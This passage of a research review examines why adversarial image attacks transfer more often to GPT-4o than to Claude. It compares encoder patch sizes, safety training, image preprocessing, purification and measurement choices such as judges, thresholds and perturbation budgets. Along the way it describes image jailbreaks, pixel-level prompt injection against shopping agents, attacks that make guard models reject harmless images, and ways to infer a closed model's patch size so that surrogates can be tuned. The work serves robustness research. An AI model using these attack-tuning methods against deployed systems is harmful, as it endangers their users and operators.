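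When the procedure started from ordinary CLIP, accuracy on questions about unaltered pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack remained at zero. When it started from an adversarially trained encoder, accuracy under that attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 2.5 points. Updating the encoder as well during this stage made the model less resistant to strong attacks. If commercial models behave similarly, a company couldn't have made an ordinary encoder robust just by adding adversarial pictures to the final stage of training. The important decision would have come earlier, when the company built or chose the encoder, so this explanation is as much about the vision encoder as about safety training.

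The idea that models are taught to be wary of odd pictures has less support. Malik and colleagues warned LLaVA in the prompt that a picture might be, or definitely was, adversarially altered. The warning helped only marginally against strong attacks when LLaVA used ordinary CLIP as its encoder, and helped more when the encoder was already robust. A prompt is much weaker than thousands of training examples, so a company that trained specifically for this might do better. But the clearest sign that a commercial system has responded warily to altered pictures is Bing Chat's refusals, and those could have come from a filter.

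McDonald and colleagues tested whether prompting a model to ignore text in a picture would protect it from instructions inside the image. They used a photograph of baseball players with an insulting sentence printed on it, and altered the pixels to make the model repeat the sentence. They measured the attack's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from success. For Delta2-LLaVA, the prompt raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. It made almost no difference for FARE-LLaVA, and the attack on ordinary LLaVA succeeded even with the prompt. The prompt also helped Delta2-LLaVA only when the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer. Resistance to instructions in images therefore seems to depend on a robust encoder, and these results give little reason to think that training on instructions alone would create one.

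A low jailbreak rate with images need not reflect how well a company has taught its model to refuse. Schlarmann and colleagues tried image jailbreaks on LLaVA with 40 harmful requests. With ordinary CLIP, the model complied with 12 requests when the image was unaltered and 24 under an attack with a budget of 16. With FARE, which involves no training in refusals, it complied with 13 and 15 under the same conditions. Schlarmann and colleagues consider these tests preliminary and warn that they may overestimate the protection.

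A model can resist adversarial images without any adversarial training. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to each picture before an ordinary LLaVA model processed it, accuracy under attack rose from near zero to about the level of robust models. The noise disrupted the carefully arranged adversarial changes but did little harm to the rest of the picture. The gain persisted when the attacker allowed for noise in general, but not when the attacker knew every detail of the defence. Transfer attackers know far less, so in their tests a company that added noise could look much like one that had trained its encoder adversarially.

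### What developers disclose

Companies publish most major models with a system card, which describes the model's safety tests and, to a lesser extent, its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "new robustness safety training techniques" and credits them with making the model harder to jailbreak. It also uses the term "adversarial training", but for a defense against prompt injection. An automated attacker, GPT-Red, writes malicious instructions, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still completing its legitimate task. In OpenAI's own tests, the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

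The card's section on vision measures whether GPT-6 Astra responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images, and reports that it generally improved on its predecessor. Neither that section nor those on jailbreaks and prompt injection describe tests with altered pixels. The section on training data and methods describes data filtering and reinforcement learning only in general terms, and doesn't mention the vision encoder.

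Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists its safety tests for agentic work, where the model acts on a user's behalf. They cover malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations and robustness to prompt injection. Anthropic lists the same tests for Claude Opus 5. Neither list includes images with altered pixels, but these lists cover only one part of the company's testing. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 then did better, with attackers succeeding 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a Gray Swan benchmark, also after 15 attempts, but the two companies may not have used the same attacks or settings.

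M-Attack's altered images fooled GPT-6 Astra less than half as often as GPT-4o. This would fit the safety-training view if GPT-6 Astra's new training techniques also covered perception. But the results for Claude don't support the idea that training a model against malicious instructions also protects it from misreading images. Anthropic's recent models resist prompt injection very well, yet M-Attack fooled Claude Sonnet 5.5 more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra. This isn't a strict test, because the published injection results are for other Claude models.

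Details about how the companies build their models are scarcer than test results. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider comparison, scoring companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI tied for last with 14.

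Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, a category that covers its size, components and architecture. A company that doesn't disclose its model's components is unlikely to explain how it trained the vision encoder. Anthropic wasn't among the companies that scored zero, and Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more. These scores are for earlier models, which Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and Grok 3. The index team also had to compile its own reports on Anthropic and xAI.

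Companies publish so little about training that the absence of a statement about adversarial images is almost worthless as evidence. If a company that had trained its encoder adversarially would leave this out of its public documents 90% of the time, and a company that hadn't would never have anything to report, then the absence of a statement multiplies the odds that a company did this training by 0.9. That would lower a starting probability of 50% to about 47%.

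## The view that the gap comes from vision encoders and image handling

Even a very fragile model with no training against adversarial images will seem to resist them if its vision encoder differs enough from the surrogate models used to create them. On this view, attack success rates in early 2025 (95% on GPT-4o and 29% on Claude 3.5) differed mainly because Claude's encoder was less like the surrogates, which were all versions of CLIP.

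Public models often differ in their vision encoders. Among the models tested in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo share one CLIP encoder, and BLIP-2 uses the related EVA-CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each have their own encoder. Developers presumably chose these encoders for accuracy and speed, without considering attacks.

Malik and colleagues tested how much the encoder matters by putting different robust encoders into LLaVA while keeping the same language model. Images made against one CLIP-based version transferred well to the other CLIP-based versions. Images also transferred well between two encoders from AdvXL, a family trained adversarially from the start. Few images transferred from one group to the other. An attacker with a surrogate from one group would therefore have judged the models in the other group resistant.

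### How the patch grid affects an alteration

Encoders cut pictures into patches of different sizes, and a simplified example shows why this could matter. An encoder first multiplies the colour values in each patch by learned weights and adds up the results, using the same weights for every patch. Suppose the picture is a single row of pixels, each patch has four pixels, and the weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1. With a perturbation budget of 8, the attacker raises the sum most by changing the four values by 8, 8, −8 and −8, which adds 32. Repeating this pattern along the row adds 32 to the sum for every patch.

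If the picture shifts by one pixel, the changes in each patch become 8, −8, −8 and 8. Multiplied by the weights, they add up to 8 − 8 + 8 − 8 = 0, so the sum stays the same even though the pixels have changed as much as before. The unshifted pattern also fails on a second encoder, which has patches of eight pixels and four weights of 1 followed by four of −1. The weighted changes there are 8 + 8 − 8 − 8 − 8 − 8 + 8 + 8 = 0, so the sum again stays the same.

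Real encoders apply hundreds of sets of weights to each patch, so a mismatch rarely cancels an alteration completely. A mismatch weakens noise most when the noise fills a single patch. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that such noise still worked when the researchers moved it to another patch, but could transfer poorly when it no longer lined up with the grid. According to *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023), a shift of one pixel can sharply reduce its success.

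Changes spread over a whole picture are also sensitive to the grid. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* attributes the almost unrelated changes in M-Attack's overlapping regions partly to this sensitivity. The changes stayed consistent on ResNet-50, an older kind of network that slides small filters across the picture and has no fixed grid.

### A test that changed only the surrogates

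The same paper's improved attack, M-Attack-V2, normally uses four surrogates. To choose them, the researchers ran the attack with pairs of surrogates that had the same patch size. The table gives the success rates, as scored by a judge model. DINOv2 is a public encoder trained on images without captions.

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
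| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |

With the 14-pixel CLIP pair, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 were 88 points apart. With the 32-pixel pair, they were 9 points apart, a gap that chance could produce with 100 images, and Gemini had the lowest rate of the three. A researcher who tested only with the 14-pixel surrogates would have concluded that Claude 3.7 was almost immune. This is the best evidence for the encoder view, because a general defence against altered images should also have worked against the 32-pixel pair.

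The results are less clear-cut when measured by matching keywords. Under the loosest rule, which requires a quarter of the keywords to match, the 32-pixel pair succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4o, 58% on Gemini and 46% on Claude. Claude's rate was up from 7% with the 14-pixel pair, but Claude was still the hardest of the three to fool.

The pairs also differ in more than patch size. The 14-pixel CLIP pair has larger encoders trained on different amounts of data, so patch size alone may not explain its 6% on Claude. The 16-pixel and 32-pixel pairs are better matched, since each combines an OpenAI encoder with one of the same size trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures. Most of the rise on Claude came between these two pairs, from 16% to 70%, which makes patch size a more likely cause.

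Results on public encoders point the same way. The researchers altered 1,000 images on one encoder at a time and scored how well the alterations carried over to others. One of the encoders they tested was OpenAI's CLIP with 32-pixel patches:

- Images made on OpenAI's CLIP of the same size, but with 16-pixel patches, scored 0.37.
- Images made on the LAION encoder with 32-pixel patches scored 0.58, although it had learned from different pictures.
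- No surrogate with smaller patches scored above 0.39.

The protection was mostly limited to encoders with large patches. Images made on the two 32-pixel encoders scored 0.53 and 0.55 on OpenAI's CLIP with 16-pixel patches, almost as high as the 0.57 for images made on the other 16-pixel encoder. An ordinary encoder with large patches can therefore resist images made on small-patch surrogates without any training against attacks, and Claude 3.7's scores follow that pattern.

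But the encoder view doesn't explain everything in the table. All four pairs fooled GPT-4o at least 79% of the time, including the DINOv2 pair, which was trained without captions. If resemblance were all that mattered, GPT-4o's encoder would have to resemble four quite different pairs. It seems more likely that GPT-4o was easy to fool in general.

A gap also remained when the attack was at its strongest. The researchers tried six mixtures of four surrogates, and every mixture included both 32-pixel encoders. These mixtures fooled Claude 3.7 between 59% and 73% of the time and GPT-4o between 97% and 99%. The smallest gap was 26 points. The remaining gap could exist because even these surrogates didn't match Claude's encoder very well, which would fit the encoder view, or because of safety training.

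### Finding the patch size with ordinary questions

Knowing the patch size of Claude's encoder would help settle this. Anthropic's guide describes 28-pixel squares, but Anthropic uses these to count and charge for tokens, and the encoder may use smaller patches. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure patch size from a model's answers alone.

They showed models a six-by-six grid of brightly coloured squares and asked for the size of the grid, which a person can see at a glance. Suppose the encoder splits images into 14-pixel patches. If each coloured square is 28 pixels wide, every patch lies inside one square and contains a single colour. The edges between squares fall between patches, so the encoder gets little direct evidence of them and the model tends to miscount. If the squares are 30 pixels wide, many patches contain an edge and counting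 becomes easier. Accuracy should therefore drop whenever the width of a square is a multiple of the patch size.

Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped at widths of 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels. Hu and colleagues used a statistical test to compare every spacing from 8 to 27 pixels, and 14 fitted best. They found the same spacing for Claude 4.5. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped at 32, 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which implies 16-pixel patches. Both companies' models seemed to process these pictures at or near their original size. The method also gave 16 pixels for Qwen3-VL, whose settings are public.

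GPT-4o showed no regular drops. This could mean that it resizes every picture to one fixed size, which would prevent most square widths from lining up with the patches. To test this, Hu and colleagues placed the coloured grid in the corner of a larger black canvas, so that they could control how much the model would shrink or enlarge it. If the canvas is L pixels wide, the model resizes it to S pixels, and its patches are P pixels wide, then the spacing T between the drops should be:

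T = P × L ÷ S

On a 448-pixel canvas, drops occurred every 14 pixels, so S ÷ P = 448 ÷ 14 = 32. The formula then predicts spacings of 15, 16 and 17 pixels for canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, which matches what Hu and colleagues found.

A picture-to-patch size ratio of 32 fits both a 448-pixel picture with 14-pixel patches and a 512-pixel picture with 16-pixel patches. To decide between such candidates, Hu and colleagues resized pictures to each size before sending them to GPT-4o. Resizing to the size the model already uses should change its answers least. In 320 cases only the 512-pixel version matched the original answer, and in 109 cases only the 448-pixel version did. The other candidates also lost to 512. Hu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o resizes pictures to 512 pixels and uses 16-pixel patches. The 512-pixel size matches the tile size in OpenAI's guide.

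The measured patches for Claude and GPT-4.1-mini are exactly half as wide as the 28 and 32 pixels given in the companies' guides. The encoders may merge each two-by-two block of patches into one unit before passing it to the language model, as some public models do. A plain 28-pixel grid would not explain why Claude's accuracy also dropped at 42 and 70 pixels.

The method assumes that the system doesn't crop the picture and that it treats height and width alike. Hu and colleagues say that outsiders can't identify the settings of a system that resizes at random or chooses crops according to the content. The full test took about 48,000 questions per configuration, though they estimate that a smaller version would cost $10 to $50.

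These measurements don't fit the surrogate test in any simple way. The 14-pixel CLIP pair scored 6% on Claude 3.7, though it should have been the best surrogate if matching patch sizes were enough. Both Claude and a 14-pixel CLIP encoder would cut the 224-pixel pictures in Li and colleagues' tests into 16 rows of 16 patches, which is a very close match. The 16-pixel pair scored highest on GPT-4o, but its two-point lead over the 14-pixel pair could easily be chance.

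M-Attack-V2 also uses random regions, so its alterations have to work at many positions on the grid, and exact alignment matters less than it did in the row-of-pixels example. The coarseness of the pattern may matter more, which would fit Li and colleagues' finding that a surrogate with larger patches contributed more on Claude 3.5. If Claude 3.7 merges its patches into 28-pixel units early on, it might respond more to coarse patterns than to fine ones. Nobody has tested this, and the cause could be some property other than patch size that the 32-pixel encoders share with Claude's.

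### Encoders that learned differently

An encoder's training method and data may matter as much as its grid. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) studied agents that shop for users. They altered the photograph of an expensive product within a perturbation budget of 8 and counted how often an agent chose that product when told to buy the cheapest item. They designed the attack around CLIP, then ran a small additional test of other encoders.

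| Encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP | 52% |
| SigLIP | 45% |
| InternViT | 39% |

Like CLIP, SigLIP learns by matching pictures with captions, but it uses a different loss, and attack success against it was 37 points lower. Qian and Kang warn that these figures are indicative, not definitive estimates for each encoder. The encoders also differ greatly in size.

In their main test, replacing the encoder with Schlarmann and colleagues' adversarially trained version of CLIP lowered the attack success rate from 82% to 58%. Simply using SigLIP or InternViT appears to have lowered it further, though the two tests may not be fully comparable. Judged only by success rates, a different encoder could look at least as robust as one that a company had trained to resist attacks.

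Qian and Kang also tested their images on commercial models, using two public vision-language models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, as surrogates. The attack succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-4o, 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% on Claude 3.5. With 200 shopping scenarios, the six-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance. The gap between the same two models was 66 points with M-Attack. The smaller gap fits the view that the choice of surrogates matters, but the task was also different. The models only had to choose between two products, and Qian and Kang assumed the attacker knew the page layout.

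Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* how badly a transfer test can underestimate a model's weakness. They studied guard models, which screen requests before another model answers them. Their attack alters a harmless picture so that the guard rejects it as unsafe. They attacked four public guard models with full access to the weights, then tried the images made for each model on the other three.

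The direct attacks succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, and the transferred images 0.7% to 3.7%. For example, images made against Llama Guard fooled Qwen-Guard 3.7% of the time, while images made against Qwen-Guard itself fooled it 85.9% of the time. A researcher who saw only the transfer result might have concluded that Qwen-Guard was very robust.

Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the guards' different vision encoders, but they didn't test this separately. Their attack used each guard's written verdict to adjust the image, so the images may have been fitted to the guard's language part as well. They also didn't try to make the images transfer. In their scenario, the attacker is a competitor who wants to disrupt a rival's service without affecting its own, so low transfer is an advantage. An attack that combined several surrogates, as M-Attack does, would probably have had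 much higher transfer rates.

A common explanation for low attack success on commercial models is that outsiders don't fully know their encoders and image handling. *JECA^2* (2026), which describes an attack on models that detect forged pictures, partly attributes its low success on closed commercial models to this. The attack succeeded 11.9% to 18.2% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise. The choice of surrogate models still matters, since adding two non-CLIP surrogates to M-Attack-V2 raised its success on GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points.

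### Resizing and other documented handling

A system can also weaken an alteration by, for example, shrinking the picture before the encoder receives it. But the resizing rules in the companies' guides have little or no effect on small pictures. Anthropic's guide lists even a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels as "not resized", and OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o shrink a picture only if its shorter side exceeds 768 pixels or its longer side exceeds 2,048.

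The pictures in Li and colleagues' tests measured 224 pixels a side. Claude would not have resized them or, since 224 is a multiple of 28, added a blank strip. If Hu and colleagues are right, GPT-4o would have enlarged them to 512 pixels. The adversarial changes would then have reached Claude's encoder more faithfully than GPT-4o's, yet Claude was much harder to fool. Documented resizing therefore can't explain the gap in those tests, though it might matter for phone photographs.

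Hu and colleagues also measured how much image handling can change a score. Using 1,000 images, three surrogates and a budget of 8, they designed one set of alterations to work after GPT-4o's handling but not after Claude's, and another set to do the opposite.

| Alterations designed for | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No particular handling | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o's handling | 86.5% | 4.5% |
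| Claude 3.7's handling | 62.5% | 18.5% |

The rate on GPT-4o varied by 24 points and the rate on Claude by 14, so image handling affects the results. But designing the alterations for Claude's handling added only 5 points, compared with an original gap of 65. The gain might have been larger if the images hadn't also had to fail on GPT-4o. Even so, most of the gap must have come from something other than the handling Hu and colleagues identified, such as the encoder or its training.

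### Compression and purification

JPEG compression shrinks picture files by discarding fine variations in colour and brightness, which could include part of an alteration. Purification goes further by adding random noise to a picture, then using an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the alteration with it. Stronger purification adds more noise, so the model redraws more of the picture. The M-Attack-V2 paper applied both treatments to its images before sending them to commercial models.

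| Treatment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Mild purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Compression had almost no effect on GPT-4o or Claude. If Claude had been harder to fool because Anthropic compressed its images this way, compressing the images sent to GPT-4o should have brought its attack success rate much closer to Claude's, but the rate fell by only two percentage points. The direct attacks in other studies also survived compression fairly well. In Shi and colleagues' study, the same quality setting lowered the success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, while two kinds of blurring lowered it to 67.0% and 61.4%. In Qian and Kang's study, heavier compression lowered it from 82% to 72%.

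Compression may reduce the success of weaker attacks more than that of stronger ones. AnyAttack fooled GPT-4o 42% of the time in Li and colleagues' test, but only 5% of the time in the M-Attack-V2 test with compression. The two tests may also have differed in other ways. A system that compresses images could therefore seem robust against an older attack and still be vulnerable to a newer one.

Purifying images could produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and Claude. After mild purification, M-Attack-V2 fooled GPT-4o 72% of the time, close to its 67% on Claude without purification. The original M-Attack fooled GPT-4o 43% of the time after mild purification and Claude 3.7 37% of the time without it. The published scores might therefore have looked much the same if Anthropic had secretly purified images and OpenAI had not.

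The same table gives some reason to doubt that Claude 3.7 was already purifying its images. If it had been, the images that fooled it would already have survived purification once, and a second round should have stopped relatively few of them. Instead, mild purification stopped about 70% of the successful attacks on Claude, compared with 27% on GPT-4o. This isn't conclusive, because the images may have only narrowly fooled Claude, in which case any further disturbance would have stopped many of them.

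Neither Anthropic's guides nor OpenAI's mention purification. Anthropic discusses JPEG compression only as something users may do before uploading, and warns that heavy compression can make text hard to read. It also says its system converts file formats, but doesn't name the formats or say whether any detail is lost. A company could purify pictures without announcing it, but it would have to run an image-generating model on every upload, and a model that redraws part of a picture may also change the small print on a scanned contract. The M-Attack-V2 paper describes its strong purification setting, the only one that stopped nearly all the attacks, as close to generating the picture anew.

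## The view that measurement produces part of the gap

M-Attack fooled the same model, Claude 3.5, 29% of the time with a perturbation budget of 16 but only 5% of the time with a budget of 8. Success rates also depend on what the researchers ask the model, how they score its answers and how many images they try, so part of the gap between model families could come from these choices.

### When two success rates are comparable

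Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this problem for text jailbreaks. They treat a success rate as an estimate of something more general, just as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates how future patients will fare. Comparing two rates is sound if they meet two conditions. The first, "conceptual coherence", means that the rates estimate comparable things. Two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on an old one, for example, are not comparable. The second, "measurement validity", means that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to.

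One of their examples of a comparison without coherence involves a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. Its developers reported that it succeeded 89% of the time on a version of Llama 2, a public model, against 31% for an older method. But they generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and picked the most promising, while they generated only one with the older method. Even if each try has just a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

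Chouldechova and colleagues also tested another version of Llama 2 on 160 requests without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, on a setting that made the answers very random, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with a similar judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model.

The same arithmetic applies to images. If an attacker had nine independent tries at each picture, each with a 29% chance of fooling Claude 3.5, at least one would succeed 95% of the time (1 − 0.71⁹). That equals M-Attack's single-try rate on GPT-4o. Real tries aren't independent, because some pictures are harder to disguise than others, so the true figure would be lower. A difference in the number of tries could still create a very large gap, but Li and colleagues scored one altered picture per pair on every model.

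### How the judge decides

A judge model can miss real successes, and it can count failures as successes. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the measured rate will be:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

In one example, attacks on two models truly succeed half the time, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first model, the judge that scores the answers recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, which gives 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second, it recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each model, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

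Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

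In the image tests by Li and colleagues, each tested model also wrote the description of the target image that the judge used for comparison. The success threshold of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is lenient, because the judge's instructions assign scores of 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but aren't highly similar. Li and colleagues also report results for stricter thresholds, using 1,000 images.

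| Score needed for success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | Gap between GPT-4o and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% | 67 points |
| Above 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% | 56 points |
| Above 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% | 37 points |
| Above 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 5 points |

Raising the threshold can shrink the gap from 67 points to 5, but the order of the models never changes, and the relative gap grows. GPT-4o's rate is about 4 times Claude's at the lowest threshold and 11 times at the highest. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes 29% of the successes on GPT-4o and 72% of those on Claude. Most of the successes on Claude were therefore loose matches, and the lenient threshold made Claude look less resistant than a strict one would have.

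Chouldechova and colleagues also mention evidence that judge models favour their own writing. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to match keywords in their tests, including in its own descriptions, so some bias is possible. The researchers checked a fifth of these matches by hand.

A change of judge makes it harder to compare results from different years. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* used GPT-4o as the judge for older models and GPT-6.1 Sol for those of autumn 2026. Results for AttackVLM, an older attack that hardly ever works, indicate how much the scoring may have shifted. Under the loosest keyword rule, it scored 4% to 9% in Li and colleagues' tests and 11% to 18% on the 2026 models. The new judge may accept looser matches, or newer models may write fuller descriptions that contain more of the keywords by chance. Either way, a difference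 of a few points between a 2025 score and a 2026 score is weak evidence of a difference in resistance.

### Refusals and vague answers

Researchers also have to decide how to count answers that are neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. In 2023, counting refusals as failed attacks made Bing Chat look more resistant than it was, and it would do the same for models that decline to identify people.

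Vague answers can matter even more. Li and colleagues counted the failed attacks in which the model called the picture something vague, such as "blurry" or "abstract". For SSA-CWA, an older attack, these made up 75% of the failures on Gemini 2.0, 29% on Claude 3.5 and 21% on GPT-4o. The attack's official success rates were 4%, 5% and 9%, in the same order. If vague answers had counted as successes, the rates would have been about 76% for Gemini, 33% for Claude and 28% for GPT-4o. Gemini would then have looked by far the weakest, because the attack often kept it from describing the picture clearly but rarely made it report the target.

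Both rules are valid. A vague answer is useless to an attacker who wants a model to report a false object, but it may be enough for one who wants to stop a model from recognising a road sign. The two rules measure different things, so their rates aren't comparable.

### A test that found the opposite order

A few months before M-Attack appeared, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* and found Claude easier to fool. Their paper is mainly about image classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list, and the chatbot test is a short addition in the supplement.

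Their surrogate was also a classifier, and the attacker's target was a label, such as "unicycle", instead of an image. While computing the alteration, the attack keeps disturbing the classifier's internal numbers, partly by mixing in numbers from other pictures and partly by adding disturbances adjusted to counteract the alteration. Only changes that work despite these disturbances remain, and they are more likely to work on other models. The budget was 16, as in M-Attack's main test.

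The researchers altered 100 pictures and asked four models whether each one was a photo of the target label, yes or no.

| Answer | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (attack succeeded) | 47 | 43 | 45 | 27 |
| No | 52 | 42 | 54 | 73 |
| Uncertain | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Refused | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The 18-point difference between Claude and GPT-4o is larger than chance would usually produce with 100 pictures. How refusals are counted also affects the ranking. Llama 3.2 had the third-highest rate of the four, at 43%, but counting only its clear answers would raise its rate to 51%, the highest.

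A yes-or-no question may inflate an attack's measured success rate because it names the attacker's target. A faint trace of a unicycle may be enough for a model to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows one, but the trace would have to be more prominent for the model to mention a unicycle when describing the picture in its own words. Some models may also be more inclined than others to agree with whatever a question suggests.

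The formula for judge errors shows how much this could matter. Suppose the attack truly succeeded on 27% of the pictures for both models, and both answered yes to all of those. If GPT-4o never answered yes to the rest but Claude did for 25% of them, Claude's measured rate would be 0.27 + 0.25 × 0.73 ≈ 0.45, as in the table. Claude is unlikely to call an ordinary photograph of a speedboat a unicycle that often, but it might do so with an altered one that looks odd. Asking the same questions about the unaltered pictures would have given a baseline, but Liang and colleagues don't report one.

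The surrogate could also explain the reversal, since Liang and colleagues used a classifier instead of versions of CLIP. Changing only the surrogates raised M-Attack-V2's success rate on Claude 3.7 from 6% to 70%, so a different surrogate could change the order of two models. The question, the surrogate and the attack all differed from those in M-Attack's test, so the published results can't show which of them reversed the order.

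### Attack settings that differ between models

For Claude 3.5, Li and colleagues also changed the step size, which is how far the attack moves each colour value at a time. They set it to 0.75 for the images they showed to Claude and 1 for the others, after finding that 0.75 generally worked better on Claude.

The choice of step size made the gap slightly smaller. The published setting worked well against Claude, with a success rate of 29% compared with 26% at a step size of 1, but it was not the best one against GPT-4o or Gemini. A step size of 2 raised the success rate from 95% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 85% on Gemini. With the most effective setting for each model, the gap between GPT-4o and Claude would have been 68 points instead of 66.

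Other settings mattered more for the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini. When the attack used a different rule for updating the pixels, it succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4o and 91% on Gemini, which reduced the gap between them from 17 points to 2, while its success rate on Claude fell to 20%. When it used much smaller regions of the picture, Gemini became easier to fool than GPT-4o, with a success rate of 63% compared with 57%, and the attack never succeeded on Claude. The order of GPT-4o and Gemini therefore depended on details of the attack, but Claude was the hardest to fool by a wide margin each time.

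### How the perturbation budget changes the gap

Li and colleagues ran M-Attack with three budgets.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | Gap between GPT-4o and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 25 points |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% | 77 points |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% | 66 points |

The gap is widest at the middle budget because attack success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. Models look equally robust at very small budgets, where almost every attack fails (a floor effect), and equally fragile at very large ones, where almost every attack succeeds (a ceiling effect). Between budgets of 8 and 16, GPT-4o's rate could rise by at most 18 points, while Claude's was further from 100% and rose by 24.

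Results on newer models show that testing with a single budget can be misleading. With a budget of 16, M-Attack-V2 fooled Grok 4.7 100% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94% of the time, so the two models seem about equally easy to fool. With a budget of 4, the rates were 57% and 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol both had a rate of 20% with a budget of 4, but their rates were 94% and 64% with a budget of 16.

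Comparing the budgets needed for similar success rates avoids much of this problem. M-Attack fooled GPT-4o 26% of the time with a budget of 4, and it fooled Claude 3.5 in 29% of cases with a budget of 16. By this measure, Claude withstood changes about four times as large, which is easier to interpret than a gap of 25, 77 or 66 points.

No single perturbation budget is clearly best for ranking models. A larger budget produces more successful attacks to compare, but it also makes the changes to the images easier to see. In a small study reported in the M-Attack-V2 paper, people who were looking for alterations spotted 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8.

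### Sampling error

Most of these scores come from 100 pairs of images, and another 100 would give somewhat different results. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a success rate p measured on n images, it is:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

For Claude's 29%, this gives √(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 100), or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 20% to 38%. (A more exact method gives 21% to 39%.)

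The standard error for GPT-4o's 95% is about 2.2 points, so the standard error of the difference between its rate and Claude's is √(4.5² + 2.2²), or about 5 points. The gap of 66 points therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 76 points. GPT-4o and Claude were also 67 points apart in the test with 1,000 images, so the gap wasn't an accident of the first 100.

Smaller gaps need more caution. If two models have true rates near 50% and each is tested on 100 images, a difference of 14 points between them could just about arise by chance. Many of the differences between successive versions of a model, and between competing attacks, are no larger than that.

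### Variation between runs

Sampling error accounts only for the choice of images. Repeating a test on the same images can also give a different result. The M-Attack-V2 paper's tables suggest that this variation can be large, because they give several different success rates for GPT-6 Luna under what appear to be the same settings.

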